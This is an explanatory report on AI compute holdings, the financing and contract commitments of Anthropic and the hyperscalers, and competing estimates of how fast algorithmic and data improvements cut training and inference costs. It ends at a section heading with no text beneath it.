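Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing power from the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. It assumed that OpenAI had added each type of Nvidia chip in proportion to Nvidia's sales at the time, then divided the power among them. Including its share of other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, while a newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts and does 2.5 times as much work. This gave an estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million.

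The evidence for the other developers is weaker. Anthropic's capacity comes mainly from a memo that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for investors. Google and Meta own far more compute than their AI labs use, because they also run services such as ad recommendations, and Google rents chips to cloud customers. Epoch AI had to estimate how much was left for the labs. Its updated figures from September 2026 are:

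| Developer | H100-equivalents in December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but some were not yet running. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, 16 million were in use worldwide and the five developers' share was 38%. If they take two quarters, 12 million were in use and the share was 51%. The shorter delay looks more likely, because CoreWeave, a cloud company, said that installation took about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. However, chip makers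 sometimes record a sale before the buyer receives the chips, which lengthens the delay.

Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They rent much of it to smaller AI companies and other businesses, and use some for their own services. Renting helps explain how developers' compute could grow faster than the industry's total. In 2025, OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled while the world's tripled, so its share rose, but that share can't keep rising indefinitely.

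### Where the money comes from

Hyperscalers have paid for most of their capex with cash from their operations, but they now have little of that cash left over. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft generated $498 billion from operations and spent $497 billion on property and equipment, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025. The four companies and Oracle also issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, LaC News24 reported.

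Developers rely more on investors, though their revenue has grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled to a full year) rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's reportedly rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion by the end of July. Serving customers is also profitable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, or 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing.

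Anthropic has so far needed little of the money it raised. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 17 November 2026, set out a plan to sell about 801 million new shares on the stock market at $70–78 each. This would raise $56–63 billion before fees, enough to pay for about a year and a half of compute at the third-quarter rate of spending.

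Amazon and Google, which both design AI chips, have invested in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Some of the money they invest can return to them as payment for compute, so their investment is weaker evidence of Anthropic's prospects than the same amount from an outsider would be.

### Borrowing against future rent

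A developer can obtain compute without buying it by signing a long-term contract to rent it. The owner of the chips or building can then borrow against the promised rent. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in the US. In an August 2026 case study, Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan. Investors had arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

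About $35 billion of this pays for the TPU lease described earlier. The borrower is a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal. It buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic and uses the rent to repay its lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a chip company that profits from TPU sales, can take over the lease or arrange to sell the chips. Broadcom then covers any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion doesn't have this protection, and its lenders are repaid last. They receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part.

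The other $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and make available to Anthropic. Google has agreed to absorb some losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with this backing, the debt for one site, Lake Mariner in New York, pays 7.75% interest. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that investors see real risks, perhaps of construction delays.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Its best evidence is the $4.5 billion of unprotected debt, because those lenders depend on Anthropic's payments and the chips' resale value. But this was only 13% of the chip debt, and the case study covers one developer's deals with unusually strong backers. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in a similar way by 2028. On the same terms, that could require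 around $700 billion of debt and nearly $600 billion of guarantees. Lenders would have to accept more risk, or many more companies would have to provide guarantees.

Still, developers and hyperscalers currently seem to be limited more by hardware than by money. Microsoft made its latest $5 billion cut to its capex plan because other companies delivered capacity late. Anthropic had over $130 billion available when it paid extra for short-term compute, and GPU rental prices rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May.

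### Can revenue cover the commitments?

The main worry is whether Anthropic will earn enough to pay for what it has ordered. Its commitments came to about $895 billion at the start of November, almost all for compute and infrastructure. The table below lists the five largest contracts with stated amounts, using the terms that Tom's Hardware compiled and Google's updated total.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
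|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only if there is a default |
| Google | about $121 billion | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $45 billion | To May 2033 | Only after a breach or for capacity not delivered |

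Tom's Hardware estimated that these contracts would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything. That includes about $37 billion for SpaceXAI's chips, under a contract that Anthropic could cancel. The other contracts give Anthropic much less freedom, and it must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the compute.

Anthropic has some time to finance these payments because most of them fall due after September 2027. About $70 billion is due in the year to September 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. That is little more than half of the $132 billion the company held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. The total due by the end of 2030 is about $448 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Дохід Anthropic сягнув 17 мільярдів доларів перед IPO*, which leaves $378 billion for the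 39 months after September 2027, or about $116 billion a year.

In the third quarter of 2026, compute made up about 57% of Anthropic's operating expenses. If that share held, spending $116 billion a year on compute would bring total expenses to about $200 billion. To cover that from revenue, Anthropic would have to roughly triple its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or $68 billion annualised. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* similarly concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

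Whether that is likely depends on how quickly growth slows. Revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. It would triple in nine months at 47% a quarter, but would take about three years at 10%, reaching the required level in the second half of 2029, around the middle of the period. If growth were slower than that, Anthropic would have to cover the shortfall from its reserves or with new financing, and signing more contracts would increase the revenue it needs.

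There are reasons to expect slower revenue growth. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products, including its coding product Claude Code, is nearing saturation. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, although $2 billion of its expenses were non-cash charges for a donation programme. However, a shortage of compute may also have held back sales, in which case the new contracts would help revenue grow.

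Borrowing to cover a shortfall could be expensive for Anthropic. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* reports that Blackstone expects rating agencies to place the company just below investment grade, so it would pay higher interest than the hyperscalers do. It also couldn't count on suppliers to guarantee its debts indefinitely. Google spent $9.1 billion more than it generated in the third quarter. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* puts the future lease and purchase commitments of the five largest data centre builders at over $3 trillion, though some of these commitments run for decades and not all are for AI.

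Investors are already less keen on the hyperscalers' spending. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending. Customers seem more committed. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large US companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget, but steady budgets would not be enough to triple Anthropic's revenue.

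## How fast do better algorithms and data make training cheaper?

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they look at how capability and training compute have changed over time and credit algorithms with whatever improvement the extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. In AI, the remainder also includes better training data and any errors in the compute figures. Most estimates of algorithmic progress fall between 3× and 60× a year. The range is wide partly because the data are poor and partly because the studies measure different things.

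### Tracking the cheapest model at a fixed level

One method, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls "lines on a graph", starts with a capability level, such as a score of 30 on some index. The researcher lists every model that has reached the level and has a known release date and training compute. Going through the list in order of release, the researcher keeps only the models that used less compute than all earlier ones, then plots their compute on a logarithmic scale against time and fits a straight line. If the line falls by s orders of magnitude a year, then:

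yearly factor = 10^s

A slope of 1.22, for example, means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 17 each year. Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which works out to a factor of 1.7 each year.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) on models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate line for each of 12 scores. The median line gives 16× a year. An average weighted toward scores with more data gives 57×.

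The individual lines vary from 2× to 30,000× a year, because each has only a few models and some cover only a few months. In an extreme case given by Ho, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million. MIRI's steepest line, for a score of 45, covers less than seven months. Leaving it out would reduce the weighted average from 57× to about 25×, so the median is the safer of the two results.

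### Adding time to a scaling law

The second method uses models of all capability levels at once. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected data on more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and their own tests. They had the information they needed for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well each model predicted the next word in standard collections of text.

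They started from a scaling law that treats model size and data separately:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. (Their preferred version leaves out the error that no amount of compute removes, because the data were too noisy to estimate it.) They then assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as increasing N and D by a fixed percentage each year:

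L = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. The fit shows how quickly error falls with size and how quickly it falls with time at a given size. Dividing the second by the first gives g and h. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two rates add up:

yearly factor = e^(g + h)

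For example, if g were 0.35 and h were 0.69, the yearly factor would be about 2.8, and the compute needed to reach a given error would halve every eight months.

The study also found a halving time of roughly eight months. The preprint gave 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8× to 6.3× a year. In the published version, Ho and colleagues gave about eight months, with a wider interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year, even though they had lowered the confidence level to 90%. Epoch AI attributes the wider range to updated data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range close to the preprint's, at 2–6× a year.

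The result also depends on the version of the equation. The team tested about 90 versions on how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 6.1 months, or 3.9× a year, while pooling the main versions gives 7.5 months, or 3.0×. The team found no strong evidence that progress had sped up over the period.

At the pooled rate, better algorithms would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. This long-run total is an extrapolation, because the researchers never observed a saving of even 10,000× between two actual models. The lack of such an observation doesn't refute the estimate, since nobody in 2014 trained a model large enough for the comparison.

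### Separating compute from time

Developers increased compute and improved their algorithms during the same years, so a regression can easily credit one with the effect of the other. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid this by measuring the effect of compute on its own first. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then used this equation:

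C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data.

The first step was to estimate k from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Within a family b is constant, so any difference in capability must come from compute. Three generations of Meta's Llama models had enough data, with four models each, and gave an average k of 0.168. With k known, the researchers could work out b for every other model. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore:

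e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6×

Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. Llama 2 alone has a k of 0.20, which gives an estimate of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives 20×. The researchers trust the Llama 3.1 result less but found no good reason to exclude it, so their full range is 1× to 50×. When they followed the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable, the central estimate rose to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

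They also fitted lines through the cheapest models. This gave a median of about 10× but a range of 2× to 400×, and they considered it less reliable than their main estimate. MIRI disagrees because the main estimate relies on only 12 Llama models for k. Neither approach has enough data to settle the matter.

### Differences between developers

The 2024 regression assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption could bias the regression's result in either direction.

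If the developers with the largest datasets also have the best methods, perhaps because both depend on good engineering, the regression will attribute gains from those methods to data. It will then overestimate β, the benefit of more data, and so underestimate algorithmic progress.

The opposite could also happen. A developer with much better methods may not need a huge dataset to beat its rivals. Whitfill imagines Anthropic releasing a better model than xAI despite using far less data. If cases like this are common, large datasets tend to go with weaker methods. More data then looks less useful than it is, so the regression underestimates β and overestimates algorithmic progress.

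The available evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in the regression. Taken at face value, this gap means the regression overstates the growth rate by a factor of nine. The factor applies to the exponent, so 3× a year would become 3^(1/9) ≈ 1.13×, or 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the size of the models in their data, but Ho has since written that the criticism may be devastating for the estimate.

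Whitfill also ran simulations using the study's actual dataset sizes and dates, and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, and nobody knows how much they actually do.

Later work partly corrects for these differences. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its regression predicts each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from the model's training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024.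 Over about 20 months, that is a little over 3× a year.

Developers did differ widely in efficiency. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. But a single efficiency figure per developer can't capture all the variation. After allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile still used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, so some of Whitfill's bias could remain.

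Whitfill's own estimate, made with Snodin and Becker in 2025, was also about 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×. It measured capability by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate should also be less affected by this bias, because it measures the benefit of compute within families of similar models. These studies still find that compute needs fall several-fold a year, so a true rate of only 13% looks unlikely.

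### Catch-up and frontier progress

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from using "progress" in two senses. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the amount by which better algorithms improve the best model a developer could train with a given amount of compute.

The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the measure used, as data from Mertens and colleagues show. Among ten major developers, the compute of the smallest model to reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over roughly two years, or about 7× a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or about 90× a year. Shared progress in the same dataset was a little over 3× a year. Shared progress describes the average model, whereas the smallest model to reach a score is by definition exceptional and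 may owe its efficiency to a particular developer's methods or to specialised training.

Catching up is in some ways easier than being first, because followers know that a capability is possible and may learn how the first developer achieved it. They can also use distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took about 3% of its training compute. The saving looks large because the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Since that model had to exist first, the result doesn't show that anyone could have reached a new level of capability with so little compute.

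This is why the *Rosetta Stone* study excluded models known to be distilled. MIRI included them because existing models will normally be available to help train later ones. Both choices make sense for each study's question, but developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so nobody can reliably separate distilled models from the rest.

Frontier progress is harder to measure because it depends on how well an older method would have worked with today's compute, and nobody spends hundreds of millions of dollars to test that. The *Rosetta Stone* equation gives an indirect estimate that, with training compute held constant, better algorithms and data would have raised the capability of the best models by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on that scale is about one unit.

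For regulation, the catch-up rate matters more. Some proposals would monitor only training runs above a certain amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that as compute requirements fall, developers could train dangerous models below such a threshold, or on small clusters that no regulator monitors. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. After three years, it would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if requirements fell 3× a year, but only 4.6 × 10²⁰ if they fell 60× a year, which is less than a five-hundredth of the compute used for GPT-3. No study has tracked such a rapid decline for close to three years, which is a reason not to project MIRI's highest rate (60×) that far ahead.

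### Post-training and benchmark scores

The 2024 study covers only pre-training. Later estimates use the scores of finished models, which include the benefits of post-training, but their compute figures often leave out the compute used for post-training. MIRI thinks this was below 10% of pre-training compute for most of the models it used. The share was much higher for models such as Grok 4, and leaving it out understates the compute used to train them.

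Reasoning models raise a further problem, because they achieve higher scores partly by doing more work on each question. MIRI compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, performed better than Qwen2.5-72B with roughly a tenth of the training compute, but it generated so much more text while reasoning that it cost users more to run.

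The roughly tenfold saving from early reasoning methods also makes recent rates hard to extrapolate. A study covering only 2023 to 2025 averages that jump over two years, so it may report a yearly rate that developers can't sustain without another improvement of similar size.

Benchmark scores can exaggerate progress too. Developers tune newer models to well-known benchmarks, and test questions sometimes end up in the training data. The Artificial Analysis index also includes tasks that require software tools, which few developers trained models to use in 2023. Ho thinks these problems should lower the estimates only slightly, because newer models have also improved at tasks outside the benchmarks.

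Progress may also differ between skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limit fitted to earlier models described later ones with an error below 2%, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. Mertens and colleagues also found faster shared progress on a mathematics benchmark, 11-fold compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. A single yearly rate may therefore overstate progress in some skills and understate it in others.

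### The falling cost of running models

Another widely quoted figure, 3× a year, concerns inference, which means running a model after training. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the price of running models on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens they used by the market price of those tokens from April 2024 onwards. For the models that offered the best performance for their price, the price of reaching a given score fell by an estimated 5–10× a year.

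Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and from companies cutting their profit margins. To remove the effect of profit margins, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep prices close to costs. After they divided by the fall in hardware prices, a fall of about 3× a year remained. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 3.2×, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×.

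Inference can become cheaper without training becoming cheaper. For example, a developer can spend more on training a small model for longer than usual to save money on inference. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, Steven Byrnes argues that distillation explains most of the decline in inference costs. As the largest models improve, so do the small models that developers distil from them.

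Byrnes therefore takes little reassurance from the agreement between this figure, the 2024 study's result of about 3× and a guess of 4× by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some hardware growth twice. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%, the company might count their work as a 1.5× algorithmic gain. But anyone who estimates the training run's compute from the larger number of chips at 60% utilisation has already included that gain.

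One of the newest estimates, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), combines training and inference. Tadepalli studied whether AI systems could speed up their own development, which depends partly on how much they cost to run. The estimate gives half the weight to the inference figure from *The Price of Progress* and splits the rest between three training estimates, for a combined 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.5× to 7.5×). The three training estimates alone would average just under 2×, but one of them deliberately leaves out gains that grow with scale.

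### Choosing a rate

| Estimate | What it measures | Factor per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute for a given prediction error | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× (90%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given capability score | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Training compute for a given time horizon | about 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
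| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers on MMLU-Pro | a little over 3× | – |
| MIRI | Catch-up progress, 2023 to 2025 | 16× or 57× | 2× to 30,000× for single lines |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference cost, without hardware gains | about 3× | 1.5× to 6.8× (90%, GPQA Diamond) |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of inference and training estimates | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× (95%) |
| Ho's best guess, February 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

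Scher's own best guess for catch-up progress is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Both this estimate and Ho's are judgements based on evidence of uneven quality. Ho's is higher than most of the training estimates because it includes post-training, for which there is almost no public compute data. Anthropic has informally estimated progress in post-training alone at 3× a year, without explaining the figure. If that is right, and it multiplies with 3× a year from pre-training, the total would be 9× a year, which roughly illustrates how a figure near 10× could arise.

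Direct comparisons between models give lower rates. Epoch AI used how MMLU scores rose with compute among older GPT models to estimate that gpt-oss-20b's lead over GPT-3 amounts to a rate of 2–5× a year.

Byrnes compares GPT-2 with nanochat, at a much smaller scale. Nanochat, built by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100-fold saving, which includes better data and better use of the chips, means costs fell by a factor of about 1.9 a year.

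Both comparisons probably miss most of the recent gain from post-training, and gains at GPT-2's scale may be smaller than those at the frontier. Controlled experiments that retrain older designs account for only about 2.2× a year, though they leave out post-training. Several kinds of evidence give reasonable support for a rate of about 3× a year for pre-training. A rate of 10× a year for all training is plausible, but it depends on large gains from post-training that outsiders can't yet measure.

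## Where do the efficiency gains come from, and do they depend on scale?

Epoch AI points out that if training became 10× more efficient every year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models have fairly similar designs, so new algorithms alone can hardly explain such a difference. Much of the gain may come from better training data, or from a few older inventions that become more valuable as developers use more compute.

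### Testing innovations one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to find out which innovations had saved the most compute (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Their November 2026 revision changed many of the figures. Gundlach also led the study of inference prices described above.

They began with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, let each token draw directly on any earlier token in the text. Many earlier language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary.

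The researchers replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components made little difference. A newer way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function (the formula that sets a neuron's output) by 1.17, and a newer schedule for the size of training adjustments by less than 1.05. One of the largest gains, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers to keep them stable.

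Together, these changes yield less than the product of their individual gains, which is what most accounts assume they yield. For the four changes that separate an early Transformer from a modern one, multiplying the individual gains predicts a 3.55× improvement, but undoing all four at once reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. With the switch from LSTMs included, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. The researchers suggest that an old component does more harm in a modern design than it did in its original one, because designers choose components that work well together.

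They couldn't easily test some innovations at this scale, so they took estimates from other studies: about 2× for mixture-of-experts models (which activate only some of their parameters for each token), 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by 7.9, these give about 76×, far below the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies.

### Two gains that grow with compute

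The 7.9× gain applies to tiny models trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. To see whether the gain changed with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each type. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers, so ten times as much compute cuts the removable error by 14% in an LSTM and 19% in a Transformer. Early Transformers had an exponent of 0.089, which suggests that later design changes barely affected how well Transformers scale.

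Setting the two curves equal shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match a modern Transformer trained with compute C:

LSTM compute ∝ C^(0.093 / 0.067) ≈ C^1.39

The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain is proportional to C^0.39, where C is compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. According to Epoch AI, the first version of the study found a gain of 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, both within the range of its experiments. An innovation is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain changes with compute like this.

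Another scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models. Under their formula, a developer with ten times as much compute would make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind found that size and data should grow at about the same rate. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained with the same compute but a quarter of the data.

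The Kaplan rule departs further from the best division as compute grows, so correcting it becomes more valuable. By the formula Gundlach and colleagues derive, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 46 at 10²⁵.

The study combines these gains at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend for notable models in 2023, though far less than GPT-4 used. The switch to early Transformers contributes 352×, the Chinchilla correction 3.7× and all the scale-independent innovations together 2.6×:

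352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400 (3,360 before rounding)

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, and the Transformer alone makes up 72%. The total works out to about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. It is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the researchers suggest that better data, innovations they left out or errors in their exponents could explain the gap.

### How one invention can look like continuing progress

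Suppose a developer switches from LSTMs to Transformers when the gain is 10×. It then makes no further improvement to its algorithms, but increases its training compute 5× a year. Using the exponent of 0.39:

| Years after the switch | Training compute | Gain measured against LSTMs | Gain measured against the first Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10× | 1× |
| 1 | 5 | 19× | 1× |
| 2 | 25 | 35× | 1× |
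| 3 | 125 | 65× | 1× |

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference algorithm. The rate would be 87% a year when measured against LSTMs, but zero when measured against the first Transformer. If compute stopped growing, the gain over LSTMs would stay at the level it had reached.

Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example in which mixture-of-experts models improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and 0% against ordinary Transformers. The 0% assumes that mixture-of-experts designs save a constant 2×, which newer evidence contradicts.

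Holding compute fixed shows how much of the historical rate of progress depends on this effect. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, 2026) uses figures from the first version of the study, which put the total gain at 21,400× when compute follows its historical growth but only 155× when compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. On a log scale, progress at fixed compute was about half as fast, and nearly all of it came from the Transformer.

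### How far the small experiments reach

The study's main weakness is how far it extrapolates. Epoch AI notes that the runs in the first version stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions reached up to 10²³. In the revised version, the main total still applies to a compute scale four to five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Nobody has trained an LSTM anywhere near that scale, so the curves might bend long before reaching it.

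Small errors in the exponents also produce very large errors in the total when extrapolated this far. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the result measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they also let the small-scale results vary, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. Their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gives a total of 6,930×, about twice the figure in the revised text. The finding that scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is much more stable than the total.

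LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years finding good training settings for large Transformers and far less time on large LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Earlier comparisons also had mixed results. One on speech found that Transformers scaled better than LSTMs, while one on translation found little difference.

The evidence of scale-dependence is better for mixture-of-experts models. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. The advantage over ordinary models grew with compute, and their formula predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP for a design that activates about 3% of its experts. They then trained a model with 0.85 billion active parameters, which matched an ordinary 6.1-billion-parameter model trained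 on the same trillion tokens. This test was at roughly the scale of the prediction, so it confirms the size of the gain there, but a single comparison can't confirm how quickly the gain grows.

The NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition that began in 2024, provides evidence on efficiency gains at a small, fixed model size. Contestants train a model with about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until it reaches a fixed prediction error on a fixed dataset of text. The fastest time on eight H100 chips wins, and each record includes its code and training history. Together with the original GPT-2, these records suggest that the FLOP required fell about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026, or roughly 30-fold in total.

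The speedrun can't show how much an innovation would save in a much larger model, or how much developers gain from better data. Its result may also overstate the gains in other settings, because contestants look for tricks that suit one target, and some of these probably don't work at other sizes. But it shows that algorithms can keep improving without larger training runs.

The first version of the Gundlach study gives almost the same rate as the speedrun at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 1.58× a year from 2012 to 2023. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because most of the study's gain comes from the switch to Transformers, which happened before the period the speedrun covers. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the study's experiments imply a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun trend implies 6.8×, perhaps because the experiments left out some useful innovations.

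### The case for better data

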